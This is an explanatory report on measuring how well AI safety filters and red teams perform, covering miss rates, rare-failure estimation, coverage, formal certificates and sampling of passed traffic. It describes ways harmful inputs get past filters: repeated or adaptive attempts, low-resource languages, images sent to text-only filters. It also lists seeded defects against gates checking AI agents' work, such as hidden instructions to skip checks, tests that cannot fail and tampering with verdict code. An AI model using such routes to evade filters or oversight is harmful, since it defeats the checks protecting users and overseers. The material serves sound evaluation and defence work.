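
Several tests from 2026 measured both misses and wrongful blocks. The medical test by Li and colleagues is closest to the running example of 1,000 benign requests. In that test, OpenAI's moderation filter passed 998 of 1,000 benign clinical questions but missed 594 of 1,100 harmful queries.

| Filter and test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation, medical queries (Li and colleagues) | 54% | 0.2% |
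| Llama-Guard-3-1B, medical queries (Li and colleagues) | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| PolyGuard-8B, prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, models' written reasoning (Wu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, altered Russian requests | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen Guard, mixed texts (Harsh and colleagues) | 16.0% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard, mixed texts (Harsh and colleagues) | 75.1% | 21% |

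The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the filters. Even within the medical test, a filter might classify the benign questions by their format rather than their content, because they came from a medical licensing exam.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes two more filters with nearly clean benign records. One blocked 1 of 1,805 benign prompts and the other blocked 3, while Llama Guard blocked 33. Because Llama Guard also stopped more attacks, the paper attributes the two filters' low figures to more permissive rules, not better filtering.

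A test with only harmful inputs can't detect wrongful blocks, so a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* warns that catch rates on its prompt injection sets, which contain only attacks, need to be read alongside a measurement of wrongful blocks. Across all the paper's tests, its filter wrongly blocked 26.8% of benign inputs.

Adding benign inputs doesn't help if the results on them don't affect the ranking. Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 filters by catch rate because they consider misses more dangerous than wrongful blocks. A filter that blocked every text would have come first, and its F1 score of about 71% would have been higher than those of eight of the 14 real filters. That score is so high because more than half of the texts were harmful.

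Measuring discrimination, the catch rate minus the false-block rate, would reveal such a filter. Discrimination is about 4 percentage points for GPT-OSS Safeguard, barely better than chance, and about −10 points for MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier.

A result like that can come from a poor filter or a poor test. GPT-OSS Safeguard did well in Wu and colleagues' test, with an F1 score of 87% on prompts, so Harsh and colleagues' labels probably explain part of its failure. Their results for different cut-offs imply that about four-fifths of the texts they labelled safe had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Careful human reviewers might therefore disagree about many of the texts that the filter appeared to block wrongly.

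### Failures too rare to count

Researchers have developed methods for estimating failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. They built these methods for language models' outputs, where the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why such rates matter. They gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could have inflated the 74.0% figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

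Their method, importance sampling, uses a less safe version of the model to produce harmful answers more often. They make this version by changing the model's internal activity as it writes. They then give each harmful answer a weight to correct for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × sum over harmful answers of [probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model]

Here *k* is the number of answers sampled. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

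The method requires access to both models' probabilities and a reliable judge of harm. The unsafe model must also be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the real model can. If the unsafe model almost never produces one kind, the sample will probably contain no answers of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a different form of amplification. They start with a model before and after safety training and compare the probabilities that each version gives to the next word or word fragment. Reversing the change, and then going further in the same direction, makes failures common enough to count. Their method measures the failure rate at one amplified setting and how quickly its logarithm changes there, then extends a straight line back to the real model:

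estimated rate = amplified rate × exp(−*d* × slope)

The distance *d* is the number of steps between the amplified setting and the real model, where one step is the size of the change made by safety training. In the main example, a model writes code to compare two secret values and sometimes uses an insecure comparison. It did so in 124 of 1,024 attempts at the amplified setting, whereas 2,000 attempts with the real model typically produced no insecure comparisons.

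Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured by direct counting. The exceptions included one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. The method assumes that the straight line holds all the way back to the real model, and it requires the probabilities from both versions. The tests covered only short coding tasks with one base model, Qwen3-8B.

When failures took several forms, importance sampling sometimes did much worse. In one case, the amplified model's failures included none of the real model's. Reweighting the amplified failures gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while the straight line gave one about 1.3 times too high.

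The algorithm by Nazeri and colleagues searches for harmful answers to a single prompt and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If the judge of harm is correct, the true rate of harmful answers to that prompt is at least as high as this sum. The method can therefore prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

All three methods estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt, while a filter's miss rate depends mainly on which harmful inputs it receives. The filter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* returns whichever verdict its model assigns the higher probability, so repeated runs on the same input should give the same verdict and add no information.

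The methods fit better when a filter writes out its reasoning, with some randomness, before giving a verdict. Such a filter might block a particular attack 9,999 times in 10,000, so a tester who ran it once would almost certainly see it blocked. An attacker who sent the same input 10,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting it through at least once.

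## How to judge what a red team has covered

A filter's miss rate depends on which harmful inputs the testers chose. In Young's study, new prompts cut one filter's catch rate from about 90% to about a third, though the filter hadn't changed. Red teams also choose their inputs, so a report of no misses means little unless the reader knows what the team tried.

Red teamers call the range of what they have tried "coverage". According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), their main aim seems to be a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", which they organise with lists of attack types and harms. The paper also says AI red teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

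### The test inputs and the attacker's inputs

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that depends on a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as a success, how common each harmful goal is, and the conditions attackers work under. Changing any of these changes the quantity, even if the system stays the same. A filter's miss rate is the success rate of harmful inputs against it, so the same argument applies to it.

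The number of attempts is one such condition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, those attackers would get past the same safeguards only about 7% of the time with a single attempt.

Kaur gives a formal version of the problem. Let *Q* be the distribution of harmful inputs in the test and *P* their distribution in real use. Suppose the filter misses every input in some region *A* and catches everything else. Then

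miss rate in the test = *Q*(*A*)

miss rate in use = *P*(*A*)

A low miss rate in testing does not imply a low miss rate in use. If one in 1,000 test inputs falls in *A*, the set of inputs the filter misses, a test with 300 inputs has a 74% chance of finding no misses. By the rule of three, the tester could then correctly report a miss rate below 1% for inputs drawn from the test distribution *Q*. If attackers discover *A* and draw 90% of their inputs from it, the miss rate in use is 90%. A larger test would eventually find *A*, but only if *Q* can produce inputs from it.

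To say anything about real use, a tester needs an assumption that links *P* to *Q*. One option is to assume that no kind of harmful input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test. The miss rate in use is then at most *k* times the miss rate in the test. The 1% bound becomes 5% if *k* = 5, and 100%, which is no bound, if *k* = 100. A small *k* may be reasonable for people who ask harmful questions in plain words and give up when the filter blocks them, but there is no obvious limit on *k* for attackers who repeat whatever works.

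Some differences between test and use are easier to correct. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that act only on inputs they are confident about. Its formal guarantees apply only to the distribution used to certify them. In one experiment, precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%. Reweighting the earlier results to match the new mixture restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the inputs looked the same but the correct answers had changed.

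A tester can use the same correction if the filter's miss rate for each known kind of attack stays fixed and only the mix of attacks changes. The correction can't give a miss rate for a kind of attack that nobody tested.

Kaur also compared two standard collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary traffic. One similarity measure was based on words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. On these measures, prompts within the benchmarks had similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.19, while the scores between benchmark prompts and user queries were 0.057 and 0.055. By other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

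We can learn little from these results about a filter's miss rate, which depends only on harmful inputs. We should expect harmful prompts to differ from ordinary ones. Kaur acknowledges that the user queries represent ordinary use and that a benchmark could be very different from them yet similar to real attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none, so we don't know how closely AdvBench or HarmBench resembles them.

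### One campaign is one trial

A skilled red teamer uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next, so the attempts aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start over with a different person, or a different random seed if the attacker is automated, and use no information from the first.

Counting attempts instead of campaigns can make a filter look much safer than the evidence supports. If three people each run a campaign of 100 attempts and none gets anything past the filter, a tester who treats these as 300 independent trials will report a miss rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. The correct count is zero successes in three campaigns, and at the same confidence level the upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 63%.

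Three failed campaigns can still be strong evidence if the red team is good at telling safe filters from unsafe ones. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe filter, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Kaur measures the evidence from a failed campaign in bits, where each bit doubles the odds that the filter is safe:

bits per failed campaign = log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

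Suppose a team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe filters and 10% of safe ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail if the filter is safe (0.9 versus 0.1), so a failure gives log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of evidence that the filter is safe. Someone who began with even odds should be 90% sure of that after one failed campaign.

Suppose another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe filters and 85% of safe ones. Because it usually succeeds either way, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe filter as against an unsafe one. Five failed campaigns in a row give 2.92 bits of evidence that the filter is safe, slightly less than one failure by the first team.

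| Success against unsafe filters | Success against safe filters | Failed campaigns | Odds of "safe" multiplied by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 81 | 6.34 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 0 |

The two teams have the same success rate against unsafe filters, so that rate alone can't show whose failed campaigns are stronger evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on the gap between a team's success rates against unsafe and safe filters. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match the 3.17 bits of evidence from one failed campaign, if the unacceptable failure rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate half that. These success rates are illustrative, not measurements of real red teams.

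A team can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. For a filter, the control could be an old version with a known weakness, or a copy trained without examples of one kind of harm. The red team attacks it without knowing where the weakness is. Kaur says laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a red team failed because the filter was strong or because the team was weak.

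The control needs several campaigns too. If a team succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against it, the 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If *q*₁ is actually 55% and *q*₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign only doubles the odds that the filter is safe, instead of multiplying them by nine. The measured *q*₁ will also be too high if the control's weakness is more obvious than the weaknesses in the filter under test.

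Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a filter that the tester already knows to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*₀ when no estimate is possible, since this can only understate the evidence.

### Averages that hide a gap

Even a good red team can spend most of its effort on one kind of attack, and its overall miss rate will then mostly reflect that kind. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), for example, describes a system in which AI agents write software for checking mathematical proofs, and automatic gates accept or reject their work. Philipp tested the gates with a catalogue of seeded defects, which are faults planted on purpose that the gates should reject.

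| Kind of seeded defect | Number tested | Passed by the gates before repair |
|---|---|---|
| False proofs | 5 | 0 |
| Changes to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instructions to skip a check | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that can't fail | 7 | 7 |
| Tampering with the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |
| Errors in translating code into logic | 39 | 0 |
| **All** | **61** | **14** |

The pooled miss rate of 23% describes none of the six kinds of defect well. It is low mainly because 39 of the 61 defects were translation errors, and 36 of those came from the existing test suite of the component meant to catch them. Without the translation errors, the miss rate is 64%. The average of the six kinds' miss rates is 53%. An attacker would care only that one kind of defect, tests that can't fail, got through every time, including a test that compared a file with itself.

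The small classes leave a lot of uncertainty. On its own, a result of zero misses in five false proofs is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. The better evidence for that class is a mathematical proof that the checker accepts no false proofs.

Philipp repaired the gates and ran the catalogue again, and the repaired gates stopped every defect. Philipp points out that this shows only that the repairs stop these attacks, not that they would stop the next variant. After a first repair to the code that prints verdicts, an outside reviewer found two more ways to tamper with it. The catalogue also contains only attacks that somebody thought of.

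Language can hide a similar gap. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) built GlobalLies, a collection of requests to write articles about false claims. They filled in 440 templates with names and places from 195 countries, translated everything into eight languages, and ran the resulting 669,280 prompts through three versions of Llama Guard.

| Language | Share of prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged |
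|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

The average across the eight languages is 36.8%, four times the figure for Igbo. An English-only test would have given 42.6%. Because the templates were the same in every language, a difference in topics can't explain the gap. Native speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of the translated Igbo names correct, so mistranslated names probably don't explain it either.

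The absolute rates are easier to dispute. Khan and colleagues expected the filter to flag every prompt, but they acknowledge that many fit none of its categories of harm. One is a request for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. That claim is misleading but defames nobody, so the filter may be following its own rules when it passes the prompt. This objection applies equally in every language, so it doesn't explain the low rate in Igbo.

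The figures also include no benign prompts, so a filter that tends to flag anything written in Urdu would score well on the Urdu prompts without recognising misinformation. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes such a shortcut, in which a non-Latin script alone raises a filter's harm score. HaloGuard's developers designed training data to remove it, and at every major stage of training they measured both wrongful blocks and misses on about 29,000 items in 17 languages, which did not include Igbo.

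Each channel also needs its own count, since a text-only filter catches nothing that arrives as an image. A test plan can be a grid, with a cell for each combination of harm, language and channel. Ten kinds of harm, eight languages and two channels make 160 cells. A test with 300 harmful inputs would put an average of fewer than two in each. To show a miss rate below 5% in every cell, the filter would have to catch 59 out of 59 harmful inputs per cell, or 9,440 in all.

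Few teams have the resources for that, but they can publish the number of cases and misses in each cell, including the empty ones. They can then concentrate on the cells where a miss would do the most damage or where the filter had little training data.

The worst cell in a large grid can look bad by chance. If the true miss rate were 5% everywhere and each of the 160 cells had 20 cases, two or three cells would probably show a miss rate of 20% or more. A tester should try new cases in the worst cells before concluding that the filter has a gap there.

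### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A grid contains only the categories its designers thought of. A method from wartime code-breaking can estimate how much remains unseen, provided the trials are independent draws from one source. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, which reported work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next trial shows a new kind = *f*₁ / *n*

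where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of trials.

This works because each trial in the record can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the rest. Its kind is missing from the other trials only if that kind was seen exactly once. That is true of *f*₁ of the *n* trials, so *f*₁/*n* is a reasonable forecast of the chance that the next trial will be of a new kind.

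Suppose a red team sends 500 harmful inputs to a filter and 60 get through, a miss rate of 12%. Three kinds of failure account for 40 of the misses, and the other 20 are each of a different kind. The Good–Turing estimate is 20/500, so the next input has about a 4% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. If the developer repaired all 23 known kinds perfectly, the miss rate against the same source of attacks would fall to about 4%.

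The estimate can be far off in unfavourable cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *n*)

With 500 trials and 95% confidence, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 23 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 27%. The typical error is much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 2 points would take about 64,000 trials.

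The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. If it counted every miss as a separate kind, *f*₁ would be 60 and the estimate 12%. The team should define the kinds before seeing the results, because defining them afterward would let it raise or lower the estimate.

### What software testers do with the estimate

Software testers use Good–Turing in fuzzing, where they run a program on many automatically generated inputs to find faults. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

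Böhme's alternative borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to find from the number they have seen only once or twice. *STADS* (2018) treats each test input as an animal and the program's behaviour as its species, defined, for example, by the section of code that the input causes to run. An undiscovered error would count as a new species, so the chance of seeing any new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new error.

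A red team that finds no failures can still use the method by sorting the attacks it tried into kinds. Suppose the filter caught all 500 attacks and 20 kinds of attack appeared only once. About 4% (20 out of 500) of further attacks from the same source would then be of a kind the team hasn't tried. The rule of three puts the miss rate for attacks from that source below about 0.6%. The 4% is a more useful measure of coverage because it estimates the share of attacks for which the team has no direct evidence.

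One attack can reveal several new weaknesses at once, which inflates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen once. Only three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. A red team can do the same by counting each attack once, however many new weaknesses it exposes.

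Adaptive testing biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Many fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the chance of finding a bug rises as the campaign goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Red teamers who learn from each attempt also violate the estimators' assumption that the chance of finding a bug stays constant.

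Böhme says that the estimate also covers only attackers whose resources are similar to the testers' or smaller, and whose fuzzer is similar or less efficient. It excludes anything the fuzzer can't generate. For example, if an Android app fails only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault.

An attacker may choose inputs very differently from the red team. In the example with 500 inputs, kinds of failure the team had not yet seen made up about 4% of the source it drew attacks from. An attacker who finds one of them can use it every time, and the filter will then miss every input they send. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers have defeated defences that did well on fixed tests.

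### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical proof that a filter blocks every input in a region could avoid the problem of sampling, because it holds however often attackers try inputs from any part of that region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove this for three classifiers they had trained themselves, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

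Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its final step takes a weighted sum of them, converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues analysed only this final step. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a many-dimensional box around the resulting lists of numbers. The lowest weighted sum anywhere in the box is at one corner, and a short formula gives it:

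lowest sum = Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight on the *i*th number, *lᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the limits of the box in that direction, and *b* is a constant. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

No classifier passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues describe the failures as proven safety holes, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 toxic texts and counting the misses would have revealed much of the problem and also given a miss rate. Some of those texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The large box contains all the texts used to build it, so a classifier that misses even one of them is certain to fail on that box.

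The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in an earlier test, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%.

A successful proof would also have left out many toxic texts, because it would have applied only to those inside the box. When the researchers built the large box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic texts, it contained only 23 of the 100 others they had held back.

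Their second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the same toxic texts. It calculates the share of the fitted distribution above the threshold, which gives a probability instead of a guarantee for every point. They tried two thresholds, one that balanced misses against wrongful blocks and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in the test. The two thresholds were the same for Llama. The text counts below follow from the precision and recall in the paper.

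| Classifier and threshold | Toxic texts caught, of 100 | Benign texts blocked, of 100 | Share of the fitted distribution above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, low | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, low | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT's 100% came at the cost of blocking 59 of 100 benign texts, and GPT-2's 98% at the cost of blocking 83.

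The last column is inconsistent with the test results. If the Llama classifier caught only 80% of such texts, it would have had practically no chance of catching 100 in a row. The fitted distribution is probably a poor description of real toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that, for Llama, they had to use a simplified version that ignores correlations between the numbers. The 80% is therefore a better description of the statistical model than of the filter.

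Both methods depend on the texts that define the region. The researchers used only toxic texts, so they offer no certificate for privacy violations, help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Their proofs also don't cover the earlier steps, which turn a text into numbers. A disguised request could produce numbers outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply. The researchers also can't turn a hole in the region back into a text, so the developer doesn't learn which input to fix.

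Toxicity has no exact mathematical definition, so Kezins and colleagues had to define it by examples, and their guarantee can cover only harm that resembles those examples. Philipp's proof checkers could have a much stronger guarantee because mathematics defines exactly what makes a proof false.

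## How to estimate what a deployed filter has let through

Users complain about wrongful blocks, but nobody has a reason to check a message that the filter passed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives an idea of how many wrongful decisions come to light when users can contest them. Online platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, an EU law that gives users the right to appeal.

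A chatbot filter's misses are especially hard to find because the only person who sees a harmful answer is usually the one who asked for it. On a social network, other people see a harmful post and can report it.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Most patients with an abnormal result have a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but few patients with a normal result do. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction for the resulting error, which researchers call verification bias.

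In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which doctors use imaging to screen 500 patients for cancer.

| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and imaging had flagged 50 of them, for an apparent catch rate of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75% of the patients with abnormal images and only 10% of the others. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

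cancers with abnormal images ≈ 100 × 50/75 = 67

cancers with normal images ≈ 400 × 5/40 = 50

corrected catch rate = 67 / (67 + 50) = 57%

If doctors had biopsied only patients with abnormal images, every known cancer would have been one that imaging flagged, so the apparent catch rate would have been 100% however many cancers imaging had missed. An operator who reviews only blocked messages gets the same meaningless 100%. The correction can't fix this, because it needs review results for at least some of the messages the filter let through.

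The correction also assumes that the patients who had biopsies were typical of their group. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal images because they had symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make the estimate of 50 too high. An operator who checked only the passed messages that somebody had reported, then scaled up the result to all passed messages, would overestimate misses for the same reason.

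Even with typical patients, the corrected catch rate is unstable when the biopsies find few missed cancers. It would be 77% with two missed cancers instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% after finding no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

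### Random samples of passed traffic

The most direct way to estimate what a filter has let through is to check a random sample of what it passed. Lawyers do this when a court orders their client to hand over all documents relevant to a case. After searching a large collection, they draw a random sample from the "null set", the documents they don't intend to hand over, and count the relevant documents in that sample. They call this an elusion test because it measures what eluded the search.

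The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute about neck-worn cooling fans in which the parties agreed to such a test. One of them, Deal Genius, sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two that it should have handed over, according to the decision on FindLaw. That suggests about 490 such documents in the whole null set, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800.

Reviewers can estimate how many harmful messages a filter has missed by checking a random sample of the messages it passed. Suppose a filter blocked 500 messages, all of them harmful, and passed a million. Reviewers check 3,000 of the passed messages at random and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, up to about 0.1% of the passed messages could be harmful, or 1,000 in all. The filter's catch rate could therefore be as low as 500 out of 1,500, or about 33%.

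To show that the catch rate is at least 90%, the operator would have to rule out more than about 56 misses in the million, which means checking about 54,000 messages and finding none harmful. A good filter could easily fail this test, because even if it had missed only ten messages, the operator would have a 43% chance of finding at least one of them in the sample.

Small samples also give erratic estimates. The chatbot filter in the earlier example of a million messages caught 600 harmful messages and missed 400, so its true catch rate is 60%. An operator who checked 3,000 of the messages it passed would get one of these results:

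| Harmful messages found | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 333 | 64% |
| 2 | 22% | 666 | 47% |
| 3 or more | 12% | 998 or more | 38% or less |

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many items a reviewer must check to have a 95% probability of estimating a rate to within 20% of its true value. It takes about 9,500 checks if 1% of the passed items are harmful, and about 96,000 if 0.1% are. For the chatbot, where the share is 0.04%, the same formula gives about 240,000.

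An elusion test can also miss part of what got through. ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic legal documents. Its *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation* covers searches in which software ranks the documents and people read the most promising ones. Some lawyers use "null set" only for the documents nobody read. ACEDS warns elsewhere that sampling these alone can give a wrong catch rate, because it leaves out relevant documents that people read and rejected by mistake.

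Sampling can also overlook misses in a two-stage filter. In Claude Code, the slow stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. About six in ten of the resulting misses were actions that the fast stage had flagged and the slow stage had cleared. An operator who sampled only the actions that the fast stage passed would find none of these.

### Checking more of the suspicious messages

Reviewers can find more misses per hour by concentrating on messages that the filter almost blocked. They then have to weight the results to avoid exaggerating the total. This is stratified sampling. The operator sorts the passed messages into bands by score, checks a random sample from each band, and adds up the estimates:

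estimated misses = sum over bands of (messages in band / messages checked) × misses found

Suppose 10,000 of the messages the chatbot's filter passed scored just below the blocking threshold, and these include 300 of its 400 misses. Reviewers check 2,000 of the 10,000 and find 60 harmful ones. Each checked message represents five, so the estimate for this group is 300 misses. If the reviewers also checked 1,000 of the other 988,401 passed messages and found nothing harmful, the total estimate would still be 300. Applying the unweighted rate of 60 in 3,000 to all the passed messages would give about 20,000.

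The method fails for confident misses, the harmful messages that the filter scored as clearly safe. This example has 100 of them, and a sample of 1,000 from the low-scoring band has about a 90% chance of containing none. The operator would then estimate a catch rate of 67% instead of 60%. If the sample did contain one, that message would stand for 988 others, and the estimated catch rate would fall to 32%. Even when the sample contains none, the upper limit from the rule of three is almost 3,000 misses in the low-scoring band, which would mean a catch rate of about 16%.

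Harmful requests that a filter confidently scores as safe may also be the most dangerous misses, because an attacker who disguises a request well will get a low score. A filter can't give a suspicious score to traffic it never receives, such as the images on which Zhang and colleagues tested text-only filters.

One improvement is to sort the messages with a different classifier before sampling. Wei and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million reader comments from news sites, using a simple filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments. A separate language model then sorted the remaining comments into bands, and the best sampling plans reduced the number of checks by up to half compared with simple random sampling. A poor sorting model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as people make the final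 judgements and check some comments from every band. For very rare categories, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) similarly uses a classifier's scores to set each item's chance of being sampled.

Wei and colleagues also used stratified sampling to study personal attacks on six Reddit forums, checking 400 visible comments from each. On r/politics, 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, while moderators and automatic tools had removed 0.77% of all comments. Even if every removed comment was a personal attack, the catch rate was only about 10%. The paper gives an interval of 9.2% to 10.7%, which looks too narrow for 400 comments. By the paper's sample-size formula, it should be roughly 8% to 14%.

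The catch rate on r/legaladvice was 84%, but moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic, and counting those as catches inflates the figure.

### Planting known harmful cases

An operator can add harmful cases to live traffic and count how many get through, which avoids having to search for rare misses. Airports do this with X-ray screening. The machine occasionally projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who catch fewer than a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

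The operator can send known harmful messages through the live system from test accounts. Unlike a laboratory test, this checks the filter with its live settings and connections. If a filter normally catches 60% of these messages, it has about a 0.01% chance of missing ten in a row, so ten straight misses are a clear sign that something has broken.

The result applies to real attacks only if the planted cases resemble them. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 34% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. If officers caught every faulty or unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the rest.

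Planted messages can be unrealistic in similar ways, for example by being blunter than real requests. Like any fixed test set, they can also overlap with the filter's training data and omit attacks nobody thought of. Repeating them weakens the test further. The airport showed each threat image an average of about 376 times a year. A developer who retrained a filter on the planted messages it had missed, then reused them, would soon be measuring how well the filter had memorized them.

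Anthropic's study of permission prompts in Claude Code used planted commands to test people, which avoided a long wait for real dangerous ones.

### Comparing two detectors

If two detectors examine the same traffic, the overlap between their catches gives an estimate of how much both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals, where researchers mark the ones they catch and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

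Suppose detector A catches 80 harmful messages and detector B catches 50, including 40 that A also caught. A therefore caught 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If A catches the same share of all harmful messages, its 80 catches are 80% of the total, and the total is 100:

estimated total = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The two detectors caught 90 different messages between them, so about ten got past both.

This works only if a message caught by one detector is no more likely than other messages to be caught by the second. But detectors often catch and miss the same messages. Suppose there were 200 harmful messages, half of them in a language that neither detector can process. The counts of 80, 50 and 40 and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but A's true catch rate would be 40% instead of 80%.

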